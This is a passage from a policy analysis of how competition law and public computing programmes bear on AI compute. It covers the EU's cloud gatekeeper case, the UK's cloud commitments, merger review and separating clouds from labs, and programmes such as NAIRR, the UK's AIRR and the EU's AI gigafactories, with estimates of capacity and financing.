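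A rule about switching applications is weak support for that conclusion. Manganelli himself notes that the Act's explicit duty to give businesses fair access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. An amendment adding cloud services to that duty would be a safer basis for regulating the price of compute.

### The EU's gatekeeper case

In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. It opened a third into whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services.

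A service normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure miss these thresholds, but the European Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published by the Commission on 25 June, gives the preliminary view that both services should be designated, citing their size, their lasting lead and the difficulty of leaving them. It also says that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that the two companies seem to capture much of the new demand from AI.

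The Commission had not issued its final decision by 5 December 2026. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Commission would designate both services, probably within weeks. A few days later, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* still described the decision as pending.

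If the Commission confirms its view, the two companies will have six months to comply. The main duties would be:

- to let customers switch services or use several at once without technical or other restrictions;
- to let customers take their data with them, and to make some services work with competitors' products;
- not to favour their own products over those of businesses that use the platform;
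- not to use those businesses' private data to compete with them;
- not to make customers use the gatekeeper's own identification service.

CNA's sources also mentioned new conditions but gave no details. The identification rule could matter more than it seems, because every large cloud has a system that records which employees and programs may use which resources, and Manganelli says a customer who leaves has to rebuild all of it. He acknowledges that lawmakers were thinking of consumer logins such as "Sign in with Google", so a court might not apply the rule to these systems.

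A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). Actual fines have been far smaller. Apple has paid or owes €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026). The article also reports that President Trump's anger about the law has complicated trade talks.

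### Is a cloud a gateway?

ICLE mainly objects that a cloud service is not an intermediary between businesses and their customers. A shop finds buyers through Amazon's marketplace, but a bank that runs its app on Amazon's servers does not find its customers through them. ICLE compares cloud services to electricity and payroll software, which many businesses need but do not use to reach customers. Although Gmail had enough users, the Commission declined to designate it because it was not an important gateway. The only service the Commission has designated without meeting every threshold is Apple's iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users.

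ICLE also uses its evidence on prices and market shares to argue that neither company's position is entrenched. It doubts that the Commission can rely on a prediction about AI, because an EU court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace partly for "vague and hypothetical" reasoning. And it thinks the Commission is acting in the wrong order, because the Data Act's ban on switching fees has not yet taken effect and the study of whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services is not due until about May 2027.

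Supporters can answer that lawmakers put cloud computing on the DMA's list of covered services, and ICLE accepts that this makes it eligible. Manganelli explains that the thresholds undercount a cloud's users, because people who use a bank's app hosted on Amazon's cloud have no direct dealings with Amazon. The thresholds can also give a perverse result, since a cloud company that drove independent software firms out of business would have fewer business users and so be further from meeting them.

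Manganelli agrees with ICLE that renting out computing power is not in itself a gateway. He argues that the gateway is the marketplaces cloud companies run, such as Amazon Bedrock, where AI developers sell access to their models. This argument fits AI well, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and so stand between a lab and many of its customers. The ban on using business customers' data would also address the FTC's finding that at least one cloud company bases decisions on how its own models sell compared with other developers' models. But the argument supports regulating the marketplaces much more than it supports regulating the rental of computing power.

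ICLE and its opponents agree that leaving out Google is odd. ICLE treats the omission as a sign that the Commission is actually choosing companies by size. Open Markets Institute wants Google Cloud investigated as well, because regulating only its two larger competitors would give Google an unfair advantage. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that the Data Act does not address bundling, so even full enforcement would leave part of the lock-in in place.

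ICLE has the better argument about plain computing and storage, and its complaint about timing is fair. It is less convincing on marketplaces, which it mostly leaves out of its analysis.

### Voluntary commitments in the UK

Britain's CMA reached harsher conclusions than the European Commission but took less action. Its July 2025 inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that each had up to 40% of British cloud spending. Exit fees and poor connections between clouds limited customers' choice. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", Britain's rough equivalent of gatekeeper status, which would have let the CMA impose binding rules on them.

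The CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), published on 31 March, both companies agreed to waive exit fees for at least 180 days after a customer decides to move a service, and to lower the fees for using two clouds at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres to each other's and to Google's, and to give competitors a way to request better connections. The CMA cannot enforce these commitments. It opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software, and that investigation covers the licensing complaint.

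Critics saw the CMA's decision as a retreat. Tech Policy Press reported in *How the UK Retreated on Cloud and Called Its Local Media Band-Aid* that the inquiry's chair had resigned a month earlier over the "glacial" pace of reform and concerns about the CMA's independence. The CMA's own chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, though he took no part in the decision. The board argued that voluntary steps would help customers sooner and that it could still open a formal case.

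*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, six months later, the companies had connected their data centres to Google's, dropped fees for customers who leave and introduced AI tools that help customers move. Britain therefore got results on exit fees before the EU's ban takes effect. Dropping these fees was probably the cheapest concession available, since the big clouds had already cut or ended them worldwide in 2024. The CMA still wants both companies to make harder changes, so that customers can more easily manage access across clouds and move systems between them.

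In October the CMA also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. Microsoft welcomed what it called the regulator's acknowledgement that the company's position in cloud services did not justify the same status, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. Microsoft's description overstates the CMA's position, because the CMA has kept open the possibility of a full cloud investigation.

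The US FTC also opened an investigation, during the Biden administration, into Microsoft's licensing terms and whether tying its office software to its cloud locks customers in. The investigation has apparently not led to a complaint or a settlement, so it has imposed no new duties. Even a successful case would mainly help businesses that want to run Microsoft's software on another company's cloud. Large AI clusters generally run on Linux, so Microsoft's licence fees hardly affect a lab's choice of supplier.

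### Reviewing partnerships as mergers

Merger review could deal with the influence and inside information that cloud companies gained by investing in labs. A regulator could block an investment, or approve it on condition that the cloud company's own model developers never see the lab's sales figures. The FTC (2025) studied three of these partnerships but did not challenge them.

Merger law is hard to apply to most of these deals because they are not legally mergers. In 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify for review and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for compute. Merger review may still discourage investors from asking for more control,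 but it does not address the power that a supplier such as SpaceX has over Anthropic through a lease.

Merger law would be more useful if a hyperscaler tried to buy a neocloud. American regulators presume that a merger is harmful if the new company would have more than 30% of the market and the concentration index would rise by more than 100 points. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had about 17% of all AI compute and CoreWeave had 4.3%, so their combined share would be well below 30%. But Microsoft had 25% and CoreWeave about 6% of the chips that outside labs might have been able to rent. In that narrower market, the merged company would have 31% and the index would rise by about 310 points. Regulators could try to stop the purchase, but Microsoft could instead rent the same chips for several years, which would not normally trigger a review.

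### Separating clouds from labs

The most drastic remedy, separation, would make a company choose between renting out compute and building frontier models. It would remove a compute owner's motive to favour its own lab, so regulators would no longer have to check how the owner divides its chips. Narechania and Sitaraman include separation among the tools they borrow from the regulation of utilities and transport. Regulators do not propose it in the EU and UK cases.

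American railways offer a precedent. Many owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over other mines' coal, so in 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. A rule for AI with a similar gap would let Amazon keep its stake in Anthropic.

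Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind, and SpaceX would have to choose between its Grok models and renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Amazon and Microsoft would lose their in-house model teams. Oracle and CoreWeave could carry on as before.

Separation could also make compute scarcer for independent labs. If Google kept DeepMind and used all its chips itself, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents would leave the rental market, or 18% of the chips counted in that narrower market at the end of 2025. Separation would also make it harder for Google to design its chips and models together. And separating Amazon's models from its cloud would not make a hospital that relies on that cloud any less dependent on it.

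### Which compute the rules would reach

The rules fit some kinds of compute much better than others:

| | EU Data Act | EU gatekeeper duties for Amazon and Microsoft | UK commitments | Separation of clouds and labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab renting a gigawatt in the US | No | Only when it sells models in the EU through their marketplaces | No | Yes, if the owner builds models |
| Meta's private fleet | No | No | No | Only if Meta rents chips out |
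| Google's chips | Those it rents to EU customers | No | No | Yes |
| Neocloud | Yes, for EU customers | No | No | Only if it builds models |

Most of the largest contracts fall outside the Data Act and the gatekeeper duties because of where the customers are. The Data Act protects customers in the EU, and the gatekeeper duties protect businesses established there and users located there. Anthropic gets neither protection when it rents a campus in Indiana from Amazon. A French lab that rented from Microsoft would have a better claim, but the Data Act's ban on switching fees exempts services built mainly for one customer, and a dedicated cluster might well qualify for that exemption.

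Meta has had no cloud customers for these rules to protect, so none of them would affect how it uses its chips. If it starts renting out spare capacity, the Data Act will apply to its European customers. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but the gatekeeper case does not cover its cloud.

Neoclouds would gain a little from the Data Act, which makes it easier for them to win customers from Amazon, and lose a little because they have to follow the same switching rules. Amazon and Microsoft have said they will consider connecting their data centres to more clouds after Google's. Such connections would help a customer who wanted to store data with Amazon and rent chips from Nebius.

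Of the measures discussed here, only separation would remove SpaceX's right to end Anthropic's lease on 90 days' notice. A rule could instead require any compute owner with its own AI lab to give large tenants a year's notice. But according to Musk, SpaceX wanted a short lease, so under such a rule it might have charged Anthropic even more or not rented to it at all.

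## Public computing capacity

Competition law can change how Amazon or Google treats its customers, but it mostly leaves the chips with the same owners. Governments could also buy chips or reserve time on chips that others own. Supporters of public computing capacity have several aims, which require very different amounts of compute.

Research access is the most modest aim of public computing. A few thousand chips can help hundreds of university teams and young companies that could not afford their own. Holding down private prices would take far more chips, because a public cloud can only do this if many customers could move to it. National independence means that ministries, hospitals and local AI companies can keep working if a foreign supplier or its government cuts them off. European AI companies stress this aim in the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory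 Selection Process* (2026). A reserve for safety testing would let outside researchers examine AI models without asking a lab for computing time.

### Four programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing time, data and software from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre to coordinate NAIRR, with $35 million over five years. The centre cannot spend that money on chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

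CalCompute is a planned computing cloud that the state of California would own outright, preferably within the University of California. The law behind it takes effect only when the legislature funds the project, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the plan. A 14-member group is supposed to deliver a design by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. The university may accept private donations for the project, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. In January 2026 the governor proposed $573 million in additional spending for the university, none of it labelled CalCompute, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026).

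Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which started with 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). The government has since put £36 million into a sixfold expansion at Cambridge, which it planned to finish by spring 2026, according to its *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*.

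The EU's AI gigafactories will be much larger and mostly private. Under the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will finance and run up to seven sites. The EU and national governments promise only to buy computing time from them for five years. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. Each consortium needs a European-controlled coordinator, but its other members may come from countries such as the United States, and hyperscalers may rent part of the site.

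| | US NAIRR | CalCompute | UK AIRR | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | $35 million for operations | None confirmed | £225 million for Isambard-AI, £36 million for Cambridge | €1 billion firm and €4 billion conditional from the EU, matched by states |
| H100-equivalents | No fixed total | None yet | About 10,600 | At least 220,000, later 600,000 |
| Who owns the hardware | The partners | The state, if built | Public sector | The consortia |
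| Who operates it | The partners, coordinated from San Diego | Probably the University of California | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | The consortia |
| Who may use it | US researchers, teachers and students | Not settled | UK researchers and companies | Public bodies' chosen users, and paying customers |
| Private companies' part | Contribute resources | May donate | Supply equipment | Invest, run sites and rent capacity |

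The EU's AI gigafactories are behind schedule. The EU had received no bids by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026). Bids for the medium-sized sites are now due on 4 February 2027, to give governments time to settle their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November, the deadline for the large sites moved to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

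### How far the chips go

A GH200 has about the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so Isambard-AI counts as roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents. Each of Dawn's Intel chips counts as about 0.84, for a total of about 860. If the Cambridge expansion delivers the promised sixfold increase, that site will have about 5,200 and the whole AIRR about 10,600. OpenAI had about 160 times that much at the end of 2025.

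The tender is for four sites with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each and three with at least 40,000 each, or at least 220,000 in total. A second phase would raise the minimum to 600,000, about a third of what OpenAI already had. OpenAI's campus in Abilene alone has just over a million.

These machines can still do a lot, as the computing time for some typical jobs shows. The first is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that a research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer. The last is the 500-billion-parameter model used as an example at the start. The figures assume H100s running at 40% of their peak speed:

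| Job | Chip-hours | All of Isambard-AI | A large gigafactory in its first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training BLOOM | About 130,000 | 1 day | 3 hours |
| A thousand chips for six weeks | 1 million | 8 days | 1 day |
| Training the 500-billion-parameter model | 21 million | 5 months | 3 weeks |

The middle row shows about the most computing that Britain gives a start-up backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Cloud companies turned away short, large jobs of this sort in 2023, so the AIRR is well suited to research access.

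The EU's public users will get much less than a whole gigafactory. In the first phase, the EU and national governments will spend about €2 billion over five years. At €3 per H100-equivalent hour, that buys round-the-clock use of about 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of a gigafactory's minimum capacity. At €2, it buys about 23,000, or 10%. At €3, a year's public time at one large site would cover one run of the largest job in the table. The operator has to provide the chips for such a run in one block, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

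None of this is enough to hold down private prices. Even the full 220,000 would have been under 2% of the 13.7 million H100-equivalents that outside labs might have been able to rent at the end of 2025. Private owners will also set the prices for most of the gigafactories' capacity.

How independent a government can be depends on what it wants to protect. A ministry running a freely downloadable model with 500 billion parameters on 1,000 H100s, at a tenth of their peak speed, could process about 17 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 for each of 1.7 million public employees. A modest public reserve could therefore keep essential services going after a foreign cloud provider cut them off, but it could not keep a European lab level with OpenAI.

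Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by electrical power, according to *Compute Forecast* by the scenario project Europe 2031. In the forecast, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to just above 5% by 2031, when the continent would have almost 21 gigawatts. The seven gigafactories would need to supply at least 0.93 gigawatts of that at full size. The forecast counts data centres by location, including those owned by American companies, so the share that Europeans own is presumably smaller.

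Testing a finished model usually takes much less compute than training it, so even the AIRR could support serious safety research on open models. Testing a private model also requires the lab's permission. NAIRR's goals include work on interpretability and security, and CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU's smaller "AI factories" must include technical safety work. But the gigafactory tender divides public computing time between tools for developers and ready-made AI services, with no fixed share for safety testing. A reserve that commercial users could outbid or crowd out would be of little use in an emergency.

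### Compute as a commons

Garrido-Merchán proposes that the people who depend on shared compute help write its rules. He applies Ostrom's eight principles, drawn from her studies of shared resources, to AI. For compute, the most important are clear membership, allocation rules that match what members contribute, users' right to vote on those rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small.

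Suppose 40 universities pool 5,000 chips. They might divide half the computing time according to what each university pays, award 40% by competition and keep 10% for safety testing, with a yearly vote on the split. The scheduling software would record who used which chips, and elected auditors could check the records. A team that booked 500 chips and left them idle would get a warning. If it kept doing so, it would lose priority, then part of its allocation, and finally its membership. A panel of members would hear appeals. These rules follow Garrido-Merchán's principles, but he does not set out rules this specific.

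Such a system would address Marciniak's complaint that a cloud customer often has no effective way to contest a decision. But it could be slow, and existing members might vote to keep newcomers out. Garrido-Merchán finds that penalties short of exclusion are among the least developed parts of AI commons generally.

Users do not govern existing programmes such as NAIRR and EuroHPC. NAIRR's administrators set eligibility and allocations, and its new operations centre will add a user forum and other feedback channels. Garrido-Merchán thinks EuroHPC comes closest to the principle of nested authority, because national centres operate under a joint European body.

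The public also gains little power from shared chips if the results stay private. A start-up could use free time on Isambard-AI to train a model and keep the parameters private. Garrido-Merchán considers BLOOM a better example of a commons because its developers published the model, so other people can use and study it.

### Suppliers, delays and state power

Critics object that public money goes to the companies whose power it is supposed to offset. *The AI Gigafactory*, an article based on an expert discussion, warns that the sites may depend entirely on non-European hardware suppliers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the bidders, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips in equipment from HPE.

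Public buyers can avoid relying on one supplier. The Cambridge expansion uses AMD chips, Dell equipment and software from a small British company, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). While chips are scarce, a government's order may mostly change who gets them. Europe 2031 argues that putting more data centres in Europe would hardly raise the world's total computing power, because chip factories are already working close to capacity. A government's purchase still makes money for Nvidia or AMD, but Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to Microsoft.

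The complaint about delay is harder to answer. The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and originally expected to choose the winners by the end of that year. On 9 November, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called an earlier postponement "very regrettable" and said she hoped the projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Operators then have up to 18 months to open their sites, so some might not run until spring 2029.

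To limit the damage, the tender rewards bidders who install the newest chips and caps the second-phase price per unit of computing performance at the level in the original bid. But if that level is €3 an hour and the market price has fallen to €1.50 by 2029, the operator can still charge €3. The public buyers' main protection would be to refuse to sign the second contract. Old chips are less of a problem for research. CoreWeave's customers still paid for chips from 2020, and a university team with no other chips can do useful work on them.

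State ownership also gives governments more power over AI. At each gigafactory, a public body will monitor which types of users have access, approve major changes of ownership, and decide whether foreign customers that pose security concerns get access. These powers cover the whole site, including any part that a hyperscaler rents, so governments will have influence over far more compute than they pay for.

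Supporters of public computing can respond to concerns about government control by pointing out that governments already have power over private clouds, as export controls show, and that universities run Britain's public machines. A ruler who seized the entire AI Research Resource (AIRR), which has the capacity of 10,600 H100 chips, would have less than 1% of OpenAI's capacity. But these programmes are safe largely because they are small. A public fleet large enough to hold down Amazon's prices would also be worth seizing, so it would need stronger limits on the government that owned it.

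### Can public demand help smaller clouds borrow?

A public contract could also help a small cloud company get a loan. Lenders charge much less when the borrower's customer has a strong credit rating, and most EU governments are more reliable customers than a start-up. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) makes this case and projects that public purchases will attract more than €20 billion of private investment.

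The public contracts look too small to finance a gigafactory alone. In the first phase, a large gigafactory would receive about €80 million a year from public buyers. If running costs took a fifth of that and a lender wanted the remaining income to be 1.3 times the loan payments, the contract would support payments of about €49 million a year. At 5.9% interest, the rate CoreWeave paid on its Meta-backed loan, the site could borrow about €210 million over five years. Its computing equipment would have to cost at least €1.2 billion to qualify for the full EU contribution, and the EU expects a complete gigafactory to cost €4 billion to €5 billion. Public payments also begin only after the site passes a technical audit, so they do not protect the lender if construction fails.

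Bidders will therefore need other tenants that lenders trust. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* finds that only leading AI labs create workloads large enough for the gigafactories, and that Europe has only one such lab, Mistral. Some potential bidders doubt that enough companies want to rent chips to train models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The research group Open Future, in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), expects the tenants to include the American technology companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. CoreWeave's experience with Meta makes this likely. A hyperscaler's lease could support a much larger loan than the public contract, and the hyperscaler would control the part of the site it rented.

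Governments can reduce a lender's risk in other ways. Portugal has promised its bid a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if it wins. The European Investment Bank agreed to advise bidders on making their projects "bankable" and might lend to some, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

No small cloud is yet known to have borrowed against guaranteed public demand under any of the four programmes. Britain bought its machines outright, NAIRR relies on its partners' contributions, and the EU has not awarded any gigafactory contracts. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and plans to open it even if it loses the EU competition, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. It has also signed agreements with two European companies that want tens of megawatts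 from the planned gigafactory, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The company evidently did not need public demand to start the first building, though winning could let it expand the building to gigafactory size.
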